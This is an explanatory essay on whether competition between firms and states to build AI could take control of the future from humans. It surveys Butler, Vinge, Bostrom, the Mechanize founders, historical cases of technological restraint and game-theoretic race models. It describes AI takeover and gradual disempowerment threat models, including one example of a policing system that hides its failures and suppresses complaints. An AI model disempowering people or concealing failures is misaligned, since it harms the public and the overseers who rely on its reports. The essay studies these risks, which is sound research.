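# Would Competition to Build AI Cost Humans Control of the Future?

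## What is the argument that competition will take the future out of human hands?

The argument from competition holds that people could lose control over the future through ordinary rivalry between companies and between states, because those that hand more work and decisions to artificial intelligence (AI) outperform those that hand over less. This could happen even if no AI system rebels and nobody wants it to happen.

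Suppose two freight brokers, firms that match cargo with trucks, use the same AI system to price shipments and choose carriers. At one broker, an employee approves every deal, which takes ten minutes and costs a salary. The other lets the system close deals on its own within seconds. If the system chooses about as well as the employees do, the second broker quotes faster and charges less, and customers move to it. The first broker's managers may believe that a person should be responsible for each deal, but they have to copy their rival or lose business. After a few years, almost no human decisions remain in the freight market, even though nobody at either firm, and no customer, chose that for the market as a whole.

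The stakes in this invented case are small, because a regulator can order the people back in if automated freight goes badly. The worry is that the same process could happen across so much of the economy, government and the armed forces at once that no one could still give such an order.

### The argument in six premises

1. Developers can build AI that replaces human work and human judgement across most of what companies, governments and armies do. The question here is which decisions AI can take over in practice, and by what steps competition would move them.
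2. Whoever builds and uses such AI gains an advantage over those who do not. History offers a test: has every technology that promised an advantage come into use?
3. No one can hold back alone without falling behind. This is competitive pressure, the loss of money, security or position that an actor expects if it holds back while rivals do not. Formal models bear on why rivals would race when each would prefer that all slow down, and the conduct of AI companies shows whether the pressure has overridden their caution so far.
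4. No law or agreement binds all the rivals. It matters, then, whether they could agree to slow down, and whether the agreement would hold.
5. So competition settles what AI systems are like and how much they decide. Against this, developers might still have real choices about what they build, even while they compete.
6. People then lose influence over large-scale outcomes and cannot regain it. They might keep it through property, votes and AI that serves them. There is also a prior doubt, whether people ever had such control to lose.

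Everything from premise 5 on depends on premise 4. If a law or treaty binds every rival, people can still decide together how to use AI, even if it is feasible, profitable and disadvantageous to refuse. The argument is therefore a forecast about unchecked development, meaning AI development limited only by technical feasibility and profit. Some proponents also doubt that anyone could change premise 4, because they think that physical constraints and incentives, more than human choice, determine which technologies appear and how they affect society. The six premises do not require this view, which is called technological determinism.

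Premise 6 also combines two claims, that humans would lose influence and that they could not get it back. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (Whittlestone and Clarke, 2022) gives a reason for the second. Developers train AI systems to do well on something measurable, and the measure can drift away from what people care about. In the paper's example, a police force deploys AI to make a community safer. Residents report feeling safer, but people later discover that the system achieved this by driving down complaints and hiding information about failures. If people discover such failures only after AI runs much of society, correcting them may be very difficult or impossible. I don't think this establishes that the loss would be permanent, and Whittlestone and Clarke don't say it does, but it shows how a loss could go unnoticed until it was hard to reverse.

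Premise 5 covers two losses, either of which can happen without the other. Developers could lose their say over design, so that those who would rather build slower or more restricted systems end up building whatever wins. People could also lose their say over later events by delegating, which means giving an AI system decisions that a person used to make. Competition could dictate every developer's design choices and still produce obedient machines that leave their owners in charge of events. Or a developer could design a system freely, and society could later hand it nearly every decision. The freight brokers suffered only the second loss, since neither of them built the system.

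### What "control" can mean

Control over the future here means people's ability, individually or together, to make large-scale outcomes follow their choices, including the choice to change course. Writers on AI often use "loss of control" more narrowly, to mean that a system's operators can no longer restrain it. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, object that this leaves out why people wanted control. They define control as the ability to set goals and achieve them. The goals must be plausibly attainable but not inevitable, so nobody controls the sunrise. The actor must also achieve them reliably, so someone who hopes to get rich by winning the lottery does not have control over that outcome.

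Being in control in this sense requires four things. An actor must be able to set goals and change them later. It must be able to repeatedly sense what is happening, decide what to do and intervene. It needs enough capacity to cope with whatever gets in the way, which is known in the literature on control systems as requisite variety. And the goals of its parts must be compatible enough not to defeat the goals of the whole. An actor can be a person, a company, a government or even a loose community of researchers, and one actor can keep control while another loses it.

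Among the freight brokers, the rival's managers set a goal of profit and reach it, so by this standard they control their firm. The cautious managers can still run a company, but they can no longer achieve their goal of keeping people in the decisions. The public may have lost the most control, if it would prefer a market in which people answer for deals but has no way to set that goal for all brokers together. The same could happen at every scale, with organisations achieving their own goals while nobody can choose the overall direction. The framework describes this condition better than it explains how competition would cause it, and Chin and colleagues leave situations with many interacting actors largely to further work.

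They also point out that people can lose control without any AI gaining it. If AI-generated fake evidence overwhelms a court, the court can no longer do its job, even though no AI has replaced the judge.

In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, the philosopher Adam Bales divides the possible losses differently. Domination means AI systems hold illegitimate power over people. Incapacitation means people lose the capacity to build flourishing lives, in which they can get food and shelter, form social ties and do things they find meaningful. Disenfranchisement means humans no longer influence the decisions that shape civilisation. The competition argument is mainly about disenfranchisement. Disenfranchised people might still live comfortably. Their disempowerment, meaning the loss of their ability to command resources or influence outcomes, would then be relative. It would be absolute if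 they could not secure basic needs, but the competition argument needs extra steps to reach that conclusion.

Bales also gives a reason not to infer directly from powerful AI to powerless people. Power over someone is always at that person's expense, in the sense that one side has it and the other is subject to it, but the power to do things need not be at anyone's expense. A researcher who cures cancer may grow rich, and the patients gain abilities too. So if AI systems can do more, that does not by itself mean that people can do less. On Bales's account, competition for scarce resources could reduce what people can do, as could changes that make the world less hospitable to humans. Defenders of premise 6 have to show that one of these happens, or that decisions pass to AI in a way that people cannot undo.

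### Takeover, and rule by a few

In the better-known story of AI disaster, an AI system seizes power because its goals conflict with ours. In *The argument for near-term human disempowerment through AI*, Dung argues that it is practically possible to build AI capable of disempowering humanity by 2100, and that incentives and coordination problems mean someone will build it. Aligning such AI, so that it reliably does what the people it serves want, looks like a hard technical problem. Because disempowering humanity would help with a large range of misaligned goals, Dung concludes that such AI will try to do it.

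Dung's argument also involves competition, but only up to the point where the dangerous system exists. After that, the system's own goals lead to the takeover. In the competition argument, rivalry drives the loss of human control from beginning to end. A full solution to alignment would therefore remove Dung's reason for expecting a takeover, but a perfectly obedient pricing system would still push employees out of the freight market.

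The boundary is less sharp in some versions. Whittlestone and Clarke think a gradual takeover may be more plausible than a sudden one, with people realising what has happened only when society depends almost entirely on AI. They think this partly because they assume developers will not understand their systems well enough to be sure they are aligned. Bales concentrates on AI that actively seeks power, but he notes that many systems with modest goals might together disenfranchise humanity without any of them aiming to. He sets aside this possibility, which is close to what the competition argument predicts, because it needs a paper of its own.

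Rule by a few people who own AI is yet another possible outcome. Whittlestone and Clarke describe how it could arise as the companies with the largest market share use their lead in data, computing power and talent to build better products and gain still more share. Most people would lose influence, but humanity as a species would not be disenfranchised in Bales's sense, because even a dictator would be a human controlling the future. If competition continues, however, even the owners have little control over the future, because those who depart from what winning requires soon lose some of what they own.

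The two outcomes therefore partly exclude each other. If one company or state wins outright, it has no rival to fear and can do as it likes. The competition argument holds only if the rivalry lasts, or at least lasts until people have handed over too much control to take it back.

### From Butler to Alexander

The idea is older than computers. In June 1863 Samuel Butler published a letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, in The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, under the name Cellarius. He proposed that machines were developing much as living things do, only faster, and that usefulness to man shaped them as natural selection shapes plants and animals. This is an early statement of selection, meaning here the process by which designs that do better under competition become more common, whether or not anyone intends it. Butler wrote that humans were creating their own successors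 and would become to machines what the horse and the dog are to man.

Butler expected the machines to treat people kindly. They would need people to feed them, repair them and help them reproduce, so he thought the interests of the two races were inseparable. He conceded that machines might eventually reproduce without help, and that people would work towards this because they would profit from it. He proposed destroying every machine at once. If that was impossible, he wrote, this proved that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest".

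Butler's tone is mock-solemn, and his closing proof goes too far, because people can depend on something and still direct it. People cannot give up farming either, yet few would say that wheat governs them. But Butler did see that people's own interests could drive the whole process, and that his reassurance would no longer hold if machines stopped needing us.

*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) argued that competition would prevent anyone from halting progress in AI. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, presented the essay at a NASA-sponsored symposium. He expected superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all important tasks, between 2005 and 2030. He argued that progress would continue even if every government understood the threat and feared it, because advances in automation bring such economic, military or even artistic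 advantages that banning them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

That reason is strong against a ban that leaves some parties out, but much weaker against one that covers everyone and that its members can enforce. Vinge did not examine how such a ban might work. He also applied the same reasoning to design. He thought rules strict enough to make a superhuman machine safe would also make it less able than an unrestricted one, so human competition would favour the more dangerous models. If he was right, people would lose their say over design, but his argument rests on an empirical guess that safety always reduces performance. Still, he thought people had some freedom to set the initial conditions of the coming change, which he compared to an avalanche that small things can trigger.

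In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considered how people could lose control of events. He imagined people who live as software and can buy mental skills from specialists. Some buy arithmetic, then language, then the management of their own lives. Others prefer to do these things themselves, like hobbyists who knit their own cardigans, and over time they lose out to the more efficient. The process could end in a rich and technically brilliant society with nobody conscious in it. In a milder version, the workers are conscious but do only drudgery.

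Bostrom distinguishes two ways of losing such a contest. The losers may run out of resources and die out, or they may survive without shrinking in number while their share of wealth and population keeps falling. He also explains why one country's refusal to compete would fail. The country could protect its less efficient citizens by taxing outsourcing and subsidising other ways of life, but countries that cared only about output would outperform it, and selection would then operate between countries. Leaders who foresaw this might abandon the protection early, so competition could change behaviour before anyone had lost.

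Bostrom argues that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could escape this competition. It might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance, a superintelligent machine, or even a shared moral code strong enough to enforce itself. Bostrom aims to weaken confidence that evolution will go well by default, not to predict that the bad scenarios will happen. He concedes that competitors who can make alliances differ from plants and animals, since a less efficient group might survive by striking a lasting bargain with the winning side.

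Scott Alexander's essay "Meditations on Moloch" (2014) turned the pattern into a general account of social failure and brought it to a wide readership online. Moloch, a god of child sacrifice whom Alexander borrowed from a poem by Allen Ginsberg, stands for any contest in which competitors can give up something they value to gain an advantage. Those who make the trade prosper, and the rest must do the same or disappear. In the end, everyone's relative position is about the same as before, but they have all lost what they gave up. In one of his examples, some rats on an island stop making art to spend more time finding food. More of their young survive, and after enough generations no rat makes art.

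Alexander also asked why the world is not already like that. He named four restraints: spare resources, physical limits, the need of companies and politicians to please customers, workers and voters, and coordination. He feared that technology would weaken the first three. For instance, a coffee plantation has to offer conditions that workers will accept, but only until a robot can pick the coffee. He hoped for a superintelligence that shares human values and is strong enough to suppress competition for good. That would be a singleton, and people would lose control to it instead of to competition unless they could still overrule it.

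*Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on the blog Nintil, objects that the essay is too pessimistic because it seems to assume people are wholly selfish, and that assuming 95 per cent selfishness instead of 100 would make a large difference. The objection has some force where a little goodwill is enough to start cooperation or sustain a norm. It has less force against selection, which does not require everyone to be selfish. The cautious freight broker lost its customers even though its managers were not selfish.

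Later writers have applied the pattern to AI in more detail. Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that natural selection would favour AI systems over people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) contrasted a slow erosion of human influence with an abrupt takeover. The founders of the start-up Mechanize argued in 2025 that people largely cannot choose the course of technology.

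## Does every technology that offers an advantage get built?

The founders of Mechanize aim to automate all the work in the economy, and they think nobody could prevent this. Their essay *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream running down into a valley. Barriers can slow the water, but it still ends up on the valley floor. This is a strong form of technological determinism, in which people will develop "roughly the same technologies, in roughly the same order" whatever they now decide.

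If that is right, even a law or treaty that bound every rival would only postpone what it forbade.

### The case for inevitability

Simultaneous invention is the founders' main evidence. In 1886 Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently worked out how to smelt aluminium by dissolving its oxide in the molten mineral cryolite and running a current through the mixture. Ten years earlier, lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray had filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany ran their first jet engines about a month apart in 1937. The sociologist Robert K. Merton held that such multiple discovery is normal in science, and that discoveries made only once need explaining. Barnett and colleagues conclude that inventions come soon after their prerequisites, and they think AI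 fits this pattern. By their estimate, the computing power to train a language model as capable as GPT-4 first became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022.

Barnett and colleagues also point to the Aztecs and the Spanish, who had been separated for more than 10,000 years when Hernán Cortés reached Mexico in 1519. Yet both had irrigated fields, street grids around central plazas, currency, tax officials and professional armies. The researchers infer that a problem facing a society often has only one efficient solution, which different societies find independently.

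Their remaining evidence is that bans have failed. Catholic monarchies licensed and censored printing presses but could not contain Protestantism. Britain outlawed the export of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, but smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the US government classified strong encryption as a munition and promoted the Clipper Chip, a device with a back door for the authorities. That policy collapsed within five years as encryption software spread over the internet.

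Nuclear power and human cloning look like exceptions. Barnett and colleagues argue that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams do the same job at a similar cost. They consider nuclear weapons a better test, because nothing else comes close to their power, and many countries built them despite international efforts to stop their spread. They concede that human cloning appears to be a counterexample. But cloning would take decades or longer to give a country any competitive advantage, and it has been feasible for only about one generation, so they think the restraint so far proves little.

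They then argue that full automation is inevitable. A cleaner with a better vacuum still has to be in the room, while a thousand robots can clean a thousand rooms with nobody there. They therefore expect AI that replaces workers to outcompete AI that assists them. Since this applies to almost every job, they think any country that refuses to automate fully will fall far behind. The founders also think full automation would be good for people, which is a separate question from whether anyone could stop it.

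Barnett and colleagues make two claims, one much stronger than the other. Their comparison with a stream covers nearly all technology. Later they say only that efforts to prevent a technology will fail when it offers "quick, overwhelming economic or military advantages", and they allow that people may be able to delay or regulate it. The argument from competition requires only this narrower claim.

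### Bostrom's conjecture and Dafoe's mechanism

Nick Bostrom had already proposed a more guarded claim, the technological completion conjecture, in *The Future of Humanity* (2009). It states that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture covers capabilities, such as fast travel or cheap energy, but does not specify which devices will provide them or in what order they will arrive. It does not apply to a civilisation that collapses or gives up research altogether.

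The conjecture also has no deadline, so a ban that had lasted five hundred years would not be evidence against it. This makes the conjecture nearly useless for deciding what to do about AI in the coming decades. And the condition alone does not explain why a world that continued most research could not permanently ban one part of it.

In his article "On Technological Determinism" (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe argued that economic and military competition can force societies down particular technological paths. Dafoe, who later became director of frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, said in a 2025 interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours that technology merely opens a door and "it's military economic competition that forces us through". Many groups may ignore a new technology, but once one of them gains wealth or strength from it, the others come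 under pressure to adopt it too.

Dafoe's most telling example is farming. He thinks the health and welfare of the median person probably fell for a long time between the agricultural and industrial revolutions. That would be hard to explain if history simply reflected what people wanted. It is easier to explain if farming societies could feed more people and field more fighters than their neighbours, although early farmers may also have failed to foresee where farming would lead.

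Many historians and sociologists of technology reject this kind of account. When they study the history of a particular invention, such as the bicycle, they find people with competing visions who didn't know which would win, and nothing that fixed the design in advance. Dafoe argues that both sides can be right because they look at different scales. Inventors and customers choose between designs within a decade, but over centuries competition between societies favours whatever adds to wealth and power.

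His account also implies that people are freer to refuse a technology where competition is weak. A society with no dangerous neighbours can decline a useful technology with little risk, and so can rivals who all obey the same rule against it. Competition would then explain why societies often cannot refuse a technology, though refusal would remain possible in principle.

### Invention and refusal

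If two people independently invent the telephone, stopping one of them does not prevent its invention. This is strong evidence that a company cannot prevent some kind of AI merely by declining to build it. It is much weaker evidence about whether one society, or all societies together, could refuse, because a list of things that people invented twice includes only things that people were trying to invent. Hall and Héroult, for example, both wanted to make cheap aluminium, and nobody was trying to stop them.

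The evidence from isolated societies also has gaps. In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, who co-founded a start-up that builds AI for individual users, points out that the peoples of ancient Mexico put wheels on toys but did not use wheels for transport. Historians often explain this by the lack of animals to pull carts. Drago replies that people could have pushed carts themselves, and that the Incas had llamas but loaded cargo onto the animals' backs. He adds that people lost the knowledge of how to make Roman concrete for nearly two thousand years, and that many societies never formed a state. So people can have what they need for an efficient solution and still not adopt it.

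The Mechanize founders could answer that Mexico has wheels now, but the Spanish brought them when they conquered it. The example therefore counts against the claim that societies develop the same technologies in the same order, and it fits Dafoe's view that rivals force societies to adopt technologies.

Drago also objects that nothing could disprove the narrower claim. If a technology is built, the claim's supporters can say the advantage was decisive, and if nobody builds it, they can say the advantage must have been too small. The objection is fair when someone judges the advantage only after seeing what happened. It applies less to Barnett and colleagues' argument about cloning, because a government can know in advance that a cloned child will take about twenty years to grow up. A proper test would look for technologies that people gave up even though they expected, at the time, large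 and quick gains from them.

### What people have given up

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Grace lists technologies that she guesses have substantial economic value but that people have drastically slowed because of worries about safety or ethics. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas surveys technologies that people delayed, abandoned or never built, including some that many people at the time had thought inevitable. Maas groups his cases by the reason for restraint, but for the Mechanize argument it matters more how large an advantage people gave up and how soon it would have come.

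In many of these cases, people gave up very little. The physicist Edward Teller planned a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. It was never built, and ordinary hydrogen bombs could already destroy any city. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all abandoned "death dust", a weapon for scattering radioactive material. The United States also dropped a project to put half a billion copper needles into orbit and bounce its radio signals off them, since communications satellites could do the job better. All of these cases, along with nuclear power, are compatible with the Mechanize founders' argument.

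Other technologies promised a large advantage that was slow or uncertain. Grace thinks human cloning and the genetic modification of people would make countries more competitive, yet countries barely pursue them. As far as she knows, they never explicitly agreed not to. Chinese authorities imprisoned a scientist who edited the genes of babies. In the early 1990s DARPA, the US military's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more applied computing. The Soviet Union cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet. Neither government could expect quick results or be sure that its project would work.

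Some of the most striking delays have been in medicine. According to Grace, the US Food and Drug Administration barred human trials of vaccines against the bacterium strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, although infections killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Nobody was trying to block penicillin, and bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year. Grace concludes that the economic forces behind technology are weaker than people commonly think.

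These delays show that valuable inventions do not always arrive promptly, but they are weaker evidence about competition. A vaccine mostly benefits patients, and a country that lacks one does not lose markets or territory to a country that has it. The competitive pressure to develop a vaccine can therefore be weak even when the human benefit is enormous.

Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for the Mechanize founders, who chose the example themselves. Maas reports that states abandoned most of the roughly 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had undertaken or considered. The bomb offered a large advantage that no other weapon could replace. Most of these states were not conquered for lack of a bomb, so refusing a powerful technology does not always lead to ruin.

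Restraint on nuclear weapons has also been only partial. The great powers kept their bombs, and several of the countries that gave up their programmes, such as South Korea, had a nuclear-armed ally that both protected them and pressed them to stop. The risk of nuclear war remains. AI may also be harder to forgo than the bomb, because an AI system that does useful work makes its owner richer every year, while a warhead earns nothing. A country without nuclear weapons can keep up economically with one that has them, but if the Mechanize founders are right about growth, a country without advanced AI would fall behind those that have it.

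Maas also counts a 250-year ban on firearms under Japan's Tokugawa shoguns. Guns were useful, and Japanese armies had already used them in large numbers. But Japan was at peace for most of this period and largely closed to foreigners, so no rival with better weapons could take advantage of the ban. After American warships forced the country open in the 1850s, Japan acquired a modern army within a few decades.

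In none of these cases did every major rival permanently give up a technology that they all expected to bring a large, quick advantage they couldn't get any other way. So the cases refute the general claim that every technology offering an advantage gets built, but not the narrower claim about technologies expected to bring that kind of advantage. The narrower claim still has fewer examples in its favour than its supporters suggest.

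### Why restraint is easy to miss

The record may understate how often people choose not to build a technology. Weapons that governments considered but never built are far less well known than nuclear weapons. Maas writes on Verfassungsblog that when a state gives up a technology because of its risks, later observers tend to assume that it would never have worked. Some technologies that were never built may not even appear in the archives.

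People can just as easily see restraint where there was none. Maas attributes the decline of electric cars in the early twentieth century to culture, saying that Americans came to see petrol cars as more masculine and better suited to touring. But the batteries of the time were heavy and stored little energy, which could explain much of the decline. Maas has said that many of the roughly 160 candidate cases on his longer list need much more analysis. Even with a perfect list of successes, we would not know how often restraint works without also counting the failures.

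### Delay and form

Even if full automation is certain to come eventually, it still matters when it comes and what it is like. Keller, who describes himself as something of a technological determinist, argues in *Water Above the Ocean* that two countries can reach the same end by routes that leave them very different. He thinks Britain was always going to lose its empire because the empire cost too much to run. But Canada and Australia became independent slowly and peacefully, while independence in India displaced millions of people and killed hundreds of thousands. India still has border disputes with two nuclear-armed neighbours.

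Keller also uses the founders' metaphor to argue against them, pointing out that plenty of water is not at the bottom of the sea and some ice has stayed frozen for over a million years. A delay that must end some day can still outlast everyone alive. Grace similarly complains that people discussing AI treat a delay that cannot last forever as though it had no value. In their answer on cloning, the founders concede that a feasible technology can go unused for a generation. If governments could delay full automation that long, they would have time to change tax systems and laws and to find out which uses of AI were dangerous.

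Delaying a technology can also do harm. Keller expects self-driving cars to save millions of lives and blames those who would obstruct them for deaths in the meantime. He criticizes the Mechanize founders for presenting themselves as powerless to change the course of technology. He thinks they should argue openly for going faster and weigh such benefits against the risks.

Governments can also change which technology has the advantage. Drago gives the example of wind and solar power, which for a long time could not compete with coal and oil. Governments subsidised them, and as manufacturers made more of them, the price fell until they could compete. If subsidies can change the economic incentives, then those incentives are partly a matter of choice. The example has a limit, because the subsidies made renewable energy attractive without making anyone give up coal, and the world still burns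 a great deal of it.

Jan Kulveit, the first-named author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that the founders treat humanity's poor coordination as permanent. He thinks people are slowly getting better at acting together, and that a civilisation able to act deliberately could choose its technologies. He describes a race between people who build tools for coordination and people who build machines to replace workers. If better coordination takes a century and full automation takes twenty years, the improvement comes too late, and Kulveit does not show that it would come sooner. But the founders still need an argument about which will come first, and the history of printing presses and telephones cannot provide one.

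### When belief makes the forecast come true

Predictions that technology is bound to follow a certain course have a poor record. Fisher and Severini (2025) recount in *Making AI Inevitable* how the historian Henry Adams noticed in 1904 that coal production kept doubling and inferred a general law of acceleration. He later predicted that technological progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Sceptics have also relied too heavily on extrapolation. In 2005 the forecaster Theodore Modis fitted an S-shaped curve to internet adoption and predicted that adoption would level off at about 72 per cent. The figure in the United States is now around 92 per cent.

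Before the Mechanize essay appeared, the political scientists Fisher and Severini wrote that anyone who predicts a transformation by AI must defend three assumptions: that machines can be intelligent, that history will follow its past patterns, and that technology will keep improving exponentially. Anyone who calls the transformation inevitable must be certain of all three. AI has advanced a great deal since then, so doubts about what machines can do carry less weight now. The Mechanize argument also does not depend on exponential growth, because it would work even if progress were slow. But it still assumes that future societies will respond to competition as past ones did, and a treaty or a new institution would be an attempt to change that response.

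Fisher and Severini's most important argument is that if advanced AI does become inevitable, this will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed that it was. Companies and governments that think it is certain to arrive each have a reason to get there first, and their efforts bring it closer. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a similar remark by Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who wrote that influential people's belief in technology as the driver of history "has real consequences".

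In one of Maas's cases, people in England neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly thought Parliament had banned them. Similarly, a false belief that nobody can refuse a technology could speed up its development.

Drago suspects a motive here, since the founders end their essay by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. He goes too far in saying that people who really thought an outcome inevitable would not need to recruit anyone to bring it about. Someone can expect a thing to happen anyway and still want it sooner, or want a share of the profits, and the founders say openly that they want to hasten it. But if an engineer's work does hasten full automation, refusing to do that work could delay it, so the founders cannot assume that people can only bring the date forward.

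### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In late 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI told the US government that they had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that protects private messages and payments. The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, responded by asking the two companies to pause this research and leave further work to a small team that coordinated with the agency (relayed by Digg, *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, December 2026).

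On 5 December 2026 the companies published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, in which they announced no pause. They said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They also said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argued for disclosing such discoveries carefully and against slowing the research (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, December 2026). She wrote that no one can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Multiple discovery is a good reason to agree with her, because if two companies can find such weaknesses, others with similar AI may soon find them too. A country that stopped looking would still be exposed to attacks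 by those who continued.

But even a temporary secret can be useful. The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat...* (December 2026) that the unpublished discoveries had led US officials to urge a faster switch to new forms of encryption. Each month that attackers do not know about a weakness gives banks and governments more time to replace the systems that have it. The US government is also in a better position than it was in the 1990s, when it tried to restrict encryption software that anyone could copy, because this time the knowledge began inside two companies.

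Around 1940 Leo Szilárd and his colleagues persuaded other scientists to withhold papers on nuclear fission so that Germany could not use them. This probably slowed Germany down, but in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the papers had stopped appearing and guessed that the Americans were working on a bomb.

So far the companies have restricted who can see and use what they found, which is much easier than stopping the search for more. They have done so for only a few days, so it is too early to know how long the restraint will last. Still, the case is hard to reconcile with the Mechanize founders' comparison to a stream, because people are making choices that could affect who learns of the weaknesses first and how many systems are still vulnerable when they do. It is also hard to reconcile with the hope that a company will simply stop, since a frontier developer (a company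 that trains the most capable AI models of its time) has to consider what its competitors will discover.

### The claim that survives

The claim is well supported under certain conditions. If a technology offers a large, quick advantage over rivals and has no good substitute, and if several rivals can build it and no rule binds them all, then at least one will probably build it and the others will come under pressure to follow.

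AI meets most of these conditions. Maas notes on Verfassungsblog that people have found it easier to hold back a technology when it needed long development with no profitable uses along the way, when a single institution controlled it, or when the public found it repellent. AI developers can sell each improvement as they make it, several developers are at work in more than one country, and the public has been less averse to AI than it was to human cloning. It is less clear whether AI that assists people is a good substitute for AI that replaces them.

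The claim does not specify when a system will be built, how it will work, or how many decisions people will hand over to it. It also does not cover what happens if all the rivals accept a common rule. The Mechanize founders say such a rule could only delay the outcome, but most of their examples are rules that one government imposed and its rivals could ignore.

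## Why would rivals race when each would prefer that all slow down?

Some of the people competing to build AI say they would rather go more slowly. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if every other company and country joined in. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei, who runs the rival developer Anthropic, also preferred a slowdown but thought it "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* describes the two men as trapped in a prisoner's dilemma, because each would like to slow down but neither will do it alone.

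A race here means a contest in which going faster raises both an actor's chance of winning and the risk of harm. Rivals who race when each would prefer that all slow down could be in either of two games, which need different remedies. In a prisoner's dilemma, a company gains by racing even when it is certain that its rivals will slow down, so a promise to slow down means little unless someone enforces it. In a trust game, a company races only because it isn't certain that the others will slow down, and would prefer to slow down if it were.

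### One contest, two games

In the story behind the prisoner's dilemma's name, police question two suspects separately. Each gets a shorter sentence by informing on the other, whatever the other does, yet both would serve less time if both kept quiet than if both informed. The usual story for the trust game is a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each wants to hunt the stag if the other will, but a hunter who goes after the stag while the other chases hares goes hungry.

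The same contest over AI can be either game. Suppose two equally capable states each choose once between racing and pausing. Pausing means developing AI with every precaution, so one state still wins eventually. A safe win is worth 1, a safe loss is worth 0, and a catastrophe is worth −C to both states, whoever causes it. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. A state that races alone always wins, and if both make the same choice, each wins half the time. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) chose the 15 per cent figure in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* after looking at surveys of AI researchers. The other numbers are invented.

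| What the two states do | Expected payoff to the first state | If C = 1 | If C = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, the rival pauses | 0.85 − 0.15C | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| It pauses, the rival races | −0.15C | −0.15 | −0.60 |
| Both race | 0.425 − 0.15C | 0.275 | −0.175 |

A state gains by racing against a rival that pauses only if 0.85 − 0.15C is more than 0.5, which means C is below about 2.3. With C at 1, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and expect 0.275 instead of the 0.50 they would expect if both paused.

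At C = 4, the states are in a trust game. A state that is sure its rival will pause gets 0.50 by pausing and 0.25 by racing, but if the rival races, racing is the better choice. Joint pausing and joint racing are therefore both equilibria, meaning that neither state gains by changing its own choice alone. The obstacle to pausing is distrust, and the states need less trust when the danger is greater. A state should pause if it thinks the chance that its rival will pause is above 63 per cent at C = 4, or above 27 per cent at C = 10.

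A C of 2.3 means that the drop from losing safely to catastrophe is 2.3 times as large as the drop from winning to losing. Most people would probably give human extinction a much higher C, but for a government that thinks defeat by its rival would be nearly as bad as extinction, C is close to zero. The risk matters as much as the severity of the catastrophe. If racing carried a 5 per cent risk instead of 15, C would have to exceed 9 to remove the temptation to race. So two governments that agree about how terrible a catastrophe would be can still disagree about which game they are playing, if they differ on the risk or on how bad losing would be.

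### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of an AI race, in which several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because making an AI safer means giving up some speed, money or performance. The team with the highest score wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

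A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 0, the team doesn't care which team succeeds, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning instead of letting a rival win is worth s × e. But if there are n teams, it would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases the change adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain and the loss balance when s = μ/(en). If that number is above 1, teams choose full safety.

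With μ and e both at 1, two teams choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. When there are more teams, each is less likely to win, so it gives less weight to the danger of its own AI, while the gain from cutting corners stays the same. Enmity raises the risk because it makes a rival's success harder to accept. If e falls to 0.5, two teams choose complete safety and five teams face a 60 per cent risk. A larger μ lowers the risk because cutting corners then has less effect on who wins.

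By cutting safety, the two hostile teams leave themselves worse off. Each wins half the time, with an AI that works half the time, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If both had kept to full safety, each would have won just as often and had an expected payoff of 0.5.

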